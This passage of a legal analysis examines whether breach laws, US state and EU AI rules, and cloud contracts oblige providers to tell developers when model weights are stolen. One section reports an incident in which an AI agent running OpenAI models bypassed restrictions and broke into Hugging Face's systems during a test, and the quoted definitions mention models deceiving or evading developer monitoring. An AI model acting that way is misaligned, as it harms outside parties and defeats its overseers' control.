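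But these reports serve the government. A version of the FedRAMP (2025) procedures required providers to tell the programme and all of their agency customers within one hour of identifying an incident. It did not give private customers the same right, so a provider whose certified service hosts both a federal agency and the developer might have to warn the agency within an hour but owe the developer no notice under those rules.

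Providers have often ignored the procedures. In RFC-0031, FedRAMP acknowledges that most certified providers rarely notify it of an incident, and blames broad and often unclear rules.

FedRAMP launched replacement rules on June 24, 2026. Under FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026), a provider sends its initial report to the programme and its agency customers, and posts an update for "all necessary parties" on a website for sharing security information. That phrase probably doesn't cover a developer whose weights were on the affected machines, because the programme exists to protect agencies, though the developer could argue that it does. The rules also rate incidents by their potential impact on agencies, and the theft of a private company's model might have none. The law firm Sheppard Mullin (2026) described the draft rules as concerning incidents that affect federal customers'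 data.

Many providers do not have to follow the new rules yet. According to FedRAMP, the rules took effect on July 4, 2026, but only for providers seeking certification through its newer process, called 20x. Providers certified under the older process, Rev5, and those in the 20x pilot have until January 1, 2027, to comply. Until then, a Rev5 provider could still be following the older procedures.

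FedRAMP can help when a government agency has licensed a copy of the developer's model and keeps the weights on a certified cloud service. If intruders copy the weights, the provider must tell the agency. The developer would then depend on the agency to pass on the news, so the licence should require the agency to notify the developer.

The developer might instead run its own certified service for agencies on rented computers. It would then be a provider under FedRAMP as well as its host's customer, and it would owe agencies reports about intrusions that only the host could see. An older FedRAMP playbook tells providers to notify "affected customers", which the developer could cite if its host was also certified, but a contract term requiring the host to notify it would be safer.

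### Network security rules and reports to other bodies

The European Union's network security directive, NIS2, covers cloud providers and applies whether or not personal data is involved. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets out when an incident at a cloud provider is significant enough to report. The thresholds include a complete outage of more than 30 minutes and a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data related to the cloud service. Case A appears to meet the second. The provider must then send a national cybersecurity authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Under Article 23, it must tell its customers about a significant incident only "where appropriate", and only if the incident is likely to adversely affect the provision of its services. Copying weights does not interrupt the service, so the provider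 can argue, as under the US bank rule, that it need not tell the developer. Article 23 also requires providers, where applicable, to tell customers who may be affected by a significant cyber threat what they can do about it. The developer could rely on this while the intruders were still on the hosts, because it could still change its keys or move its files, but the argument is weaker once the theft is over.

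Two other US reporting regimes also require companies to inform someone other than the developer. Reports under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) go to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material incidents to investors in a public filing, which the developer would have to find itself.

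## AI laws that name model weights

Most breach rules cover model weights, if at all, only when the weights contain personal data or information that a government controls. Three US states have passed laws that mention model weights by name: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, which can include the theft of weights. A code of practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act also covers stolen weights. But all of these rules put the duty to report on the developer, who in the worked case does not know about the theft.

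### The definition of a critical safety incident

The state laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. The trillion-weight model in the worked case would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a leading model. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token would need more tokens.

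AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury" (exfiltration means copying them out)
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
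- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The final text of New York's RAISE Act, *S. 8828*, has the same definition, as does Illinois's SB 315, enacted as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

In Case A, the intruders copied the weights but nobody has been hurt, so the theft does not meet the part of the definition that mentions weights. The developer cannot rely on catastrophic risk instead. That term covers more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, but only if the loss comes from an incident in which the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.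 The model did none of these things in Case A.

Case B has the same result because the users' logs are irrelevant to these laws. Case C does too, although the lack of proof of copying would matter less under these laws than under California's breach statute. If unauthorised access to the weights had led to an injury, nobody would have to prove that the weights were copied.

A theft can become a critical safety incident months later if the thieves use the stolen weights in an attack that injures someone, because the theft has then resulted in bodily injury. By then the developer has lost most of its chance to limit the damage.

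### How harm became a requirement

SB 53 originally had no injury requirement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill would have given large developers 15 days from discovery to report to the Attorney General any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights. That would have covered Cases A and B, and probably Case C, since control of a host gives access to the weights on it.

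Legislators added the requirement shortly before the final votes. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* dates the change on weights to September 5. In its second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly committee listed the changes made since July "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, the Senate passed it on September 13, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 29.

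It is unclear who asked for this change. A spokesman for State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper that the amendments followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits and why, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

Critics thought the change defeated the purpose of reporting thefts. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told San Francisco Public Press that the exfiltration of weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, said that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. On this view, the state should learn of a theft in time to prevent an injury.

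There is a case for some limit, though. The July text would have required a report even when an employee opened a checkpoint without permission and closed it again. The state would spend time on such reports and learn little from them about public safety. But a legislature could exclude these incidents without making injury a condition for reporting.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's lawmakers passed in 2025 covered the theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them, according to the National Law Review. An incident counted only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A spokesman for the bill's author told San Francisco Public Press that qualifying incidents could include events that had not yet led to harm. The theft of a frontier model by outsiders would have had a good chance of meeting that test.

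New York then dropped this version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it. The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the act's text and adopted California's definition. Illinois adopted the same definition in July 2026. The change that California made a week before its final votes is now law in all three states.

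New York could still widen its rule. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the state's Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting requirements. The department might require developers to report thefts that have not injured anyone, although a developer could object that the legislature deliberately left such thefts out.

### Who reports, to whom and by when

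| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | January 1, 2027 |
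| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | January 1, 2027 |

The effective dates for New York and Illinois come from two law firms' summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

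All three laws have a faster rule for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly hurt people, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it has injured or killed someone, so the emergency rule, read literally, does not cover a stolen model that thieves are about to misuse if no one has been hurt yet.

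The laws define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A cloud provider that rents out computers for someone else's training run does not fit that definition on any natural reading. Some cloud providers, such as Google, also train their own frontier models. But a frontier developer must report only incidents involving "its" frontier models, which would not include a customer's model on the developer's computers. Even if the duty did apply, the provider would have to tell the state, not the customer.

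California considered regulating cloud providers directly in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether customers intended to use the clusters to train a covered model. According to the committee's September analysis, penalties for operators would have started at $50,000. The required assessment did not cover the risk of intruders attacking customers.

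The laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a provider could choose to file a report. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from others. It may pass reports to other parts of government, but none of the laws requires it to tell the developer whose model was involved. A sensible official would probably call the developer anyway. Other developers using the same provider would be less likely to hear about the incident, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the states' annual summaries must be anonymised.

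The laws address the theft of weights more directly in their rules on security plans. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it, though Illinois delays this duty until 2028. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer could promise in its framework to use only cloud providers that agree to report intrusions, though no state requires this. A developer that made this promise would have to keep it or risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028, and an auditor could ask how the developer would learn of a theft from rented computers.

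A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would remove the requirement of harm. The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte and dated July 22, would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. The developer would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Case A would qualify, but the cloud provider would still have no duty to tell anyone.

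### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI's models during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the state laws required OpenAI to report this, and concluded that they arguably did not. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. That left the use of deceptive techniques, which has several conditions:

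- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's models had bypassed its restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to complete their task, and the public reports did not establish whether they had tried to hide this.
- It must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company.
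- It must have demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet, since the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

One could argue the last point the other way. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, and OpenAI's models had just carried one out. But the risk must also be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This breach fell far short of that, though a regulator might reasonably think it made an event of that size more likely.

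The analysis covers all three laws, but only California's SB 53 was in force that July. Even if OpenAI had to report, SB 53 requires little more than the date of the incident, a short description and the reasons it qualifies.

Arnold and Llerena did not have to apply the clause on weights because the breach was not a theft of a frontier model's weights, but their main objection also applies to that clause. They point out that incident reporting is meant to produce information, yet these laws require a developer to have much of that information before its duty to report begins. A developer whose weights have been stolen may have to trace an injury to the theft before it must report either to the state. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft reportable even without harm.

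SB 53 would at most have required OpenAI to inform California. It would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, the company that had been attacked, or Hugging Face to tell its customers. Hugging Face promised to contact any affected parties directly "as required", so the extent of its duty depends on other laws and its contracts.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act calls the company that develops a model its "provider", so its duties on model providers fall on the developer, not the cloud provider. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and, as appropriate, to national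 authorities.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition does not mention weights and, like the state laws, depends on harm. The Act by itself probably does not require a report. In Case A the developer could argue that losing the model seriously harmed its property, but the definition concerns harm caused by an AI system's failures, and copying a file does not make the system fail.

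The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is wider in scope. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter sets deadlines for a first incident report, which start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
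| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer that has signed the Code would therefore have five days to report Case A, even though nobody has been hurt. It would have longer to report a death. The wording covers both theft by people and a model that copies itself out. In Case C, the developer might have to decide whether a breach is "serious" when intruders could have copied the weights but may not have.

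After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, the developer should also describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause. If the intruders got in through the cloud provider's hosts, most of that information is in the provider's logs.

The consequences for a developer that ignores the Code are less clear. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and a company in that position can argue that it is bound only by the Act's narrower definition. Even a signatory could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for failing to report something the Act does not define as a serious incident. The Commission might reply that Article 55 separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and that a developer that conceals a theft is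 not providing it.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office may also be able to share what it learns with countries outside the EU. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission and member states share information with those countries under confidentiality agreements.

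The cloud provider has no reporting duty under Article 55 when someone steals a customer's model. The Code comes closest to involving the provider, because under the Code developers should make it easier for users and other third parties to report serious incidents to them. A developer could give its cloud provider a phone number for reporting incidents, but the Code does not require the provider to report them.

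### A provider's silence

A developer can report the theft of its model weights only if it knows about the theft. Suppose intruders copy the weights in March, and the cloud provider finds out in April but doesn't tell the developer. In September the intruders use their copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under SB 53 the theft is now a critical safety incident because it resulted in a death.

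The developer may read about the attack in the news, but it has no reason to connect the attack with its own model, which the thieves ran on their own machines. Because it has not discovered the incident, its 15-day reporting period does not start. The provider knows about the theft but has no duty to report it under SB 53, because it is not the frontier developer. California therefore receives no report, and neither company has broken the law's reporting rule.

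The deadlines in New York and Illinois would not help, since they start only when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief. The Code's five-day deadline starts when the developer becomes aware. None of the AI laws has an equivalent of HIPAA's reasonable diligence rule, which might apply to a developer that never asked its cloud provider about intrusions.

Removing the harm requirement would not solve this problem either. Under the July 2025 text of SB 53, the theft would have been reportable in March, but the developer would still not have known about it. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act.

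The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised a related objection, quoted in a floor analysis of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). They argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. The law partly addresses this by letting developers file an amended report later. But an amended report helps only a developer that has started to investigate, and a developer that rents its computers may need the provider's cooperation to finish investigating.

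New York's governor acknowledged a similar limit in her memo on signing the RAISE Act, which said that a developer reporting an incident could describe the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. The final act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else, possibly its cloud provider, was responsible for the harm. These provisions may protect the developer from blame, but they do not get the information to the state any sooner.

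The cloud provider's employees have little protection if they report the theft. The California and Illinois laws protect certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but an engineer at the provider who saw the theft in the logs would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

In the EU, a government body might learn of the theft before the developer does, because NIS2 may require the cloud provider to send an early warning. But the warning does not go to the AI Office, and the officials who receive it may know only that intruders reached a data centre, not that a frontier model was stored there. The developer is best able to explain what the thieves could do with the weights, but it would still not know they had been stolen.

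## What cloud contracts promise to report

A cloud provider and a developer can agree by contract on notice of any breach they choose, including breaches that most of these laws don't cover. The large providers publish standard terms, and their promises about breaches usually appear in a data processing addendum, the part of the contract on how the provider handles customers' data. Providers wrote these addenda largely to meet the GDPR's rules for processors, including the duty in Article 33(2), but some addenda cover more than personal data.

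The outcome in Case A depends on how the provider's contract defines "Customer Data." Google and Microsoft define it as nearly anything a customer stores with them, while AWS, Amazon's cloud business, limits it to personal data. If intruders copied weights that contained no personal data, Google would have to tell the developer, Microsoft probably would have to, and AWS would not have to.

### Three definitions of "Customer Data"

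Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* requires Google to report any "Data Incident", defined as a breach of Google's security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of Customer Data on systems Google controls, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to that data. The wording closely follows the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach, with "Customer Data" in place of "personal data".

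On Google Cloud Platform, Customer Data means the data that customers and their users provide, plus "data that Customer or End Users derive from that data". The second part matters because a developer may upload only training text to Google's machines and derive the model's weights from it there. The addendum also defines "Customer Personal Data" as the personal data within the Customer Data, which implies that the rest need not be personal. An archived version, Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* (2024), defines a Data Incident the same way.

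Microsoft (2025) also defines Customer Data and Personal Data separately. In its April 2025 addendum, Customer Data is "all data, including all text, sound, video, or image files, and software" that the customer provides through the online service. The definition does not mention derived data, so Microsoft could argue that a developer never "provided" weights that were created on Microsoft's machines. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would also exclude much of what other businesses produce with cloud software.

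Microsoft's notification clause applies when the company becomes aware of "a breach of security leading to" outcomes such as loss of data or unauthorised access, according to *What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To* (Sharp, 2026). Microsoft's customer guide, *GDPR Breach Notification*, counts unlawful access to a customer's data on Microsoft's equipment as a security incident. However, Microsoft promises notice in the guide of "any personal data breach", so it is less clear whether it would notify a customer about stolen weights. The addendum is the better evidence of what Microsoft owes, and it sets out security obligations for Customer Data as well as Personal Data.

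The edition of Microsoft's addendum in force when the developer buys or renews its subscription applies until the next renewal. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that the May 2026 edition requires notice of a security incident within 72 hours. Microsoft issued another edition in November 2026.

The AWS (2025) addendum for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud that AWS runs inside the EU, defines Customer Data much more narrowly, as "the Personal Data that is uploaded to the Services". It defines a "Security Incident" as a breach of AWS's security that leads to any of the outcomes listed in Google's definition, but only for this personal data.

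The definition also appears outside the European service. AWS's *Data Processing Addendum* (2016) already limited Customer Data to personal data. On its general privacy page, AWS describes customer data as the personal data that customers upload to their accounts. Woolf announced in *New Global Amazon Web Services Data Processing Addendum* that the company's general addendum would apply worldwide whenever customers process personal data, whichever data protection law governs it.

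| | Google Cloud | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Whatever the customer provides or derives from it | Whatever the customer provides | Personal data the customer uploads |
| Weights without personal data | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Deadline | Promptly and without undue delay | 72 hours | Without undue delay |

Other providers' terms may not resemble any of these. Before renting chips from Oracle or the AI computing company CoreWeave, a developer needs to check how the contract defines a reportable incident and the data involved in one, because the phrase "customer data" alone does not establish whether the provider must report stolen weights.

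Under AWS's addendum, it might not be enough that the weights contain personal data, because that data must also have been "uploaded". A developer that trains on AWS uploads the training text but creates the weights there. The developer could argue that saving a checkpoint to AWS's storage service counts as uploading it, which seems reasonable but is open to dispute. The GDPR has no such condition, so if the weights contain personal data that it covers, AWS has to report their theft whatever "uploaded" means in the contract.

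### Whether AWS's other terms fill the gap

The AWS Customer Agreement, the main contract for AWS services, defines "Your Content" as the software and data that customers transfer to AWS and "any computational results" they derive from them (AWS, 2026). This definition covers trained weights, which are computational results in the ordinary sense.

AWS promises to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but the agreement does not require AWS to tell them if those measures fail. It does require AWS to give customers notice, generally 12 months, before discontinuing a material function they use. AWS must also tell a customer if a government orders it to hand over the customer's content, unless the law forbids it. A developer would therefore normally learn that a court had ordered AWS to surrender its model weights, but the agreement does not require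 AWS to tell the developer if the weights are stolen.

In the Service Terms, which supplement the Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) makes its data processing addendum (DPA) part of the contract for all its services when a customer processes "Customer Data (as defined in the DPA)". A developer that keeps only weights and code on AWS, with no personal data in either, has no such data, so the addendum's breach clause does not apply to it.

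A developer has a slightly stronger argument for being notified under the terms of the European Sovereign Cloud. AWS commits there to security standards that protect Your Content, and those standards require incident response plans with processes to "report security incidents". A developer could argue that AWS must therefore tell it if its weights are stolen, but the argument is weak because the standards do not specify who must receive the reports. They also mention public security bulletins, but these cover security problems in general and need not disclose that intruders took a particular customer's files.

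### Whose security, and whose customer

Google and AWS promise to report only breaches of their own security. If a thief steals a developer's password and logs in with it, the provider's systems have worked as designed, so neither company's clause is likely to apply. AWS's Customer Agreement also makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. This limit matters less because the developer's own logs should record the login. In the worked case, the intruders control the provider's hosts, so they have clearly breached the provider's security.

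The condition is harder to meet when the developer rents whole physical machines. For its Bare Metal Solution, which gives customers direct access to the hardware, Google disclaims responsibility for access controls, threat detection, logging and monitoring. Intruders who broke in through the machine's operating system would probably have breached the customer's security instead of Google's, and Google might have no record of what they did.

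Intruders may break into a provider's subcontractor instead of the provider itself. Google remains liable for everything its subcontractors do with Customer Data, and AWS remains responsible if a subcontractor causes AWS to break its addendum. Neither promise fully settles whether a break-in at a subcontractor is a breach of "Google's security" or "AWS's security". Google's definition also requires the data to be on systems that Google manages or controls. NetApp owns the servers for one of Google's storage products, so Google could dispute who controls them. Microsoft would have a weaker argument because the opening of its clause refers to a breach of security without specifying whose, and its addendum applies to environments that Microsoft or its subcontractors control.

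The providers use broader definitions when they protect information they give to others. AWS's security policy for companies that deliver professional services for it covers customers' information "in any form or format". In its rules for suppliers, Microsoft (2024) counts a breach of its confidential data as a "Data Incident" even if the data is not personal. Difficulty in drafting a broader definition is therefore unlikely to explain the narrow one in AWS's own addendum.

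Providers make all of these promises to the customer, which may not be the company that made the model. Suppose a developer licenses its weights to a bank, which runs them in its own cloud account. If intruders copy the weights from that account, the provider owes any notice to the bank. Google requires customers that process personal data on someone else's behalf to forward its notices, but only to the controller of that data. The developer's right to be told about the theft would have to come from its licence with the bank.

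### Awareness and timing

Each provider's time to notify starts when it becomes aware of the breach, but neither Google nor AWS defines awareness in its addendum. Their terms also lack an equivalent of HIPAA's rule that a company is treated as having discovered a breach once reasonable diligence would have revealed it. A provider that never reads its logs could therefore say it was unaware of the breach, although the developer might answer that the provider had failed to maintain the security it promised.

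Microsoft's 72-hour period can also start late. According to Microsoft's guide, its cloud computing service, Azure, notifies customers within 72 hours of when Microsoft "declared a breach". If an alarm goes off on a Monday and investigators declare a breach the following Monday, the developer may not hear until that Thursday, ten days after the alarm. The guide also allows Microsoft to take longer if it believes a notice would increase the risk to other customers. For example, if intruders used a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed, telling thousands of customers might also alert other attackers. But the delay would give the thieves more time with the developer's files.

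Microsoft's guide also makes an exception for personal data that Microsoft has confirmed is unintelligible, such as encrypted data whose keys are safe. The EDPB reads the GDPR more broadly and still counts the theft of encrypted personal data as a breach. Google's definition has no encryption exception, so Google would have to report the theft of encrypted logs or checkpoints.

A notice may also fail to reach the right person. Google sends notices to an email address that the customer chooses and must keep up to date. AWS may contact any of the customer's administrators by any means it chooses. Under its 2025 addendum, Microsoft may give notices by email, in an online portal or on a website, and a notice counts as given on the day Microsoft makes it available. If a developer's only listed contact is an engineer who has left, the developer may count as notified under its contract even though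 nobody read the notice.

### Cases A and B

If the provider in Case A is Google, the theft is a Data Incident, and Google must notify the developer even if the weights contain no personal data. Google does not have to examine the files to decide whether any law covers them, which avoids the difficulty that arises under the GDPR.

Google's notice would also be more useful than those required by California or the GDPR. It must describe the nature of the incident, "including the Customer resources impacted", what Google has done about it, and what Google recommends the customer do. If the intruders copied checkpoints from a particular storage area, Google would have to identify that area, and the developer would know what it kept there. Google can send the notice before it has all the details and supply the rest later.

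Microsoft would probably owe notice too. AWS would not, unless the weights contained personal data or the intruders also accessed personal data while on the hosts. Its engineers might well call the developer anyway, since AWS would risk losing the customer if it concealed the theft of their most valuable files. But the developer would have no contractual right to be told and would depend on AWS's commercial judgment.

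In Case B, all three providers owe notice because the intruders also copied the users' conversation logs. The contracts help the developer more than California's breach statute does because they cover all personal data, not just the types the statute lists. According to Woolf, AWS's addendum also applies wherever the users live.

In Case B, what the developer learns about the weights still depends on the provider. Google would have to list every affected resource, including those that held the weights. AWS has to share what it can disclose, subject to limits such as confidentiality, to help the customer notify regulators and the people affected. AWS could accurately describe the theft of the logs without mentioning the weights, as it could in the notices the law requires.

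### Case C

The provider in Case C has no proof of copying, but under these contracts unauthorised access is enough. The harder question is whether the intruders accessed the customer's data or only the machines that held it. Unlike California's statute, Google's and AWS's clauses do not mention reasonable belief, so a provider could read them as applying only when it knows the data was actually breached.

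The developer's best reply, also available under the GDPR, is that control of a host amounts to access to the readable files on it. This argument works better against Google than against AWS in one respect, because the developer can apply it to the weights themselves.

AWS's addendum adds an exclusion for an "unsuccessful Security Incident", meaning one that results in no unauthorised access to Customer Data "or to any of AWS's equipment or facilities storing Customer Data". The examples are minor events such as port scans (automated checks for ways into a system) and failed logins. The exclusion would not cover Case C, because intruders who take over a host that holds users' logs have gained access to AWS's equipment.

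AWS may still not have to report such an event, because an event can fall outside the exclusion without meeting the definition of a Security Incident, which requires one of the listed outcomes for Customer Data, such as access to it. The mismatch seems to come from changes to the 2016 addendum, under which an incident was reportable if unauthorised access to the data or the equipment led to the data being lost, disclosed or altered. AWS has since dropped equipment from the definition and made access to the data sufficient, but the exclusion still mentions equipment. A developer could reasonably argue that the exclusion would be pointless if AWS could ignore an intrusion into equipment that stored personal data. Courts often interpret ambiguous standard terms against the company that wrote them, which would help the developer.

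This argument fails for a training cluster that holds only weights and code, with no personal data. Such a cluster stores no Customer Data as the addendum defines it, so an intrusion would count as unsuccessful even if the intruders controlled the cluster for a month.

The standard terms give a developer that suspects an intrusion little power to investigate for itself. Google allows customers to audit its compliance where privacy law requires this, and may charge for it. Otherwise, customers can review Google's security certificates and auditors' reports, which need not show what happened on a particular host. AWS's European addendum refers customers who want an audit to the one AWS's external auditors already perform. If the developer asks for something else and AWS refuses, the developer may end the contract. Neither company promises to hand over the host and network logs that could settle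 Case C.

### Liability for silence

Under both Google's and AWS's contracts, notifying a customer is not an admission of fault, so the providers have one less reason to stay silent.

However, the standard terms also limit what a provider would have to pay if it failed to report a theft. Under its Customer Agreement, AWS is not liable for "the value of Your Content" or for lost profits, customers or opportunities, which are the main losses a developer would suffer from a stolen model. The exclusion applies under any legal theory, so the developer can't avoid it simply by suing for negligence instead of breach of contract, although some laws do not allow companies to limit certain kinds of liability.

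AWS also caps any remaining liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the claim. If the claim arose from storage, at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the cap for the worked case's 2 terabytes of weights would be $480, for a model that may have cost more than a hundred million dollars to train. If the claim arose from the computers that trained or ran the model, the cap could be in the hundreds of millions. Even a cap that high wouldn't help the developer much, because the agreement excludes the value of the weights.

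AWS's terms for customers in the European Union protect AWS less, because they do not limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which might include deliberately hiding a breach that AWS had a duty to report. Most American customers must arbitrate their claims, and arbitration hearings are usually private, so other developers might never learn that AWS had failed to tell a customer about a theft.

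### What large developers negotiate

The standard terms are a better guide to what a small AI company gets than to what Anthropic or OpenAI gets. A developer that commits to spend billions of dollars with a provider can negotiate its own contract and ask for notice of any intrusion near its weights. The published terms allow for this. Google's definition of Customer Data applies only if the customer's main agreement does not define the term. The AWS Service Terms treat "Company Content" and "Customer Content" as equivalent to Your Content, which suggests that some customers have agreements with different wording.

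Outsiders usually cannot see the agreements that the largest developers negotiate with their cloud providers. Under the AWS Customer Agreement, AWS's confidential information includes the "nature, content and existence" of its negotiations with a customer. In 2016 AWS treated even the details of its data processing addendum as confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether these developers have obtained a right to be told if their weights are stolen, or have relied on close working relationships with their providers.

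Securities filings can reveal some of these terms. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States generally must file contracts on which its business substantially depends, which can include a developer's contract for computing power. But the company may redact terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential, so a filed contract might show how much computing power a developer has bought but not what the provider must report after a break-in.

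Negotiation does not always improve on the standard terms. A custom definition of Customer Data that lists user records and business documents could leave out weights that Google's standard definition covers. Google's and Microsoft's addenda also override conflicting terms elsewhere in the contract, so if a developer negotiates a stricter deadline in its main agreement, the addendum's looser one may still apply.

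## Trade secret and negligence law when the developer is not told

If the contract does not require the provider to give notice, the developer must rely on general law. Trade secret law protects valuable confidential information whether or not it concerns people, so it covers weights much better than the breach statutes do. It gives the owner a claim against the thief, but it does not require the company storing the secret to report the theft. To hold the provider liable for not telling it, the developer would need a claim for negligence or fraud, and both are hard to win.

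### Why weights qualify

The main US trade secret statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under the DTSA, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive similarly requires that the information be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have been subject to reasonable steps to protect it.

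Unpublished weights are secret even if millions of people use the model, because users see only its answers. Weights are no longer secret once the developer releases them for download. The value of secret weights is easy to show, since a competitor with a stolen copy avoids the cost of training. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $2 billion developing GPT-5, according to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*.

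A defendant would probably argue that the developer's protective measures were inadequate. Storing weights with a cloud provider should not count against a developer that controls who can log in and requires the provider by contract to secure the weights. But the defendant could ask why the developer didn't use confidential computing, or why it signed a contract that didn't require anyone to tell it about a break-in.

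Developers depend on secrecy partly because other intellectual property rights may not protect weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not cover most weights, because an automated process determines the numbers. Patents for neural networks and algorithms are also difficult to get, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's memo *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026). A developer whose weights become public may therefore have no other intellectual property right to rely on.

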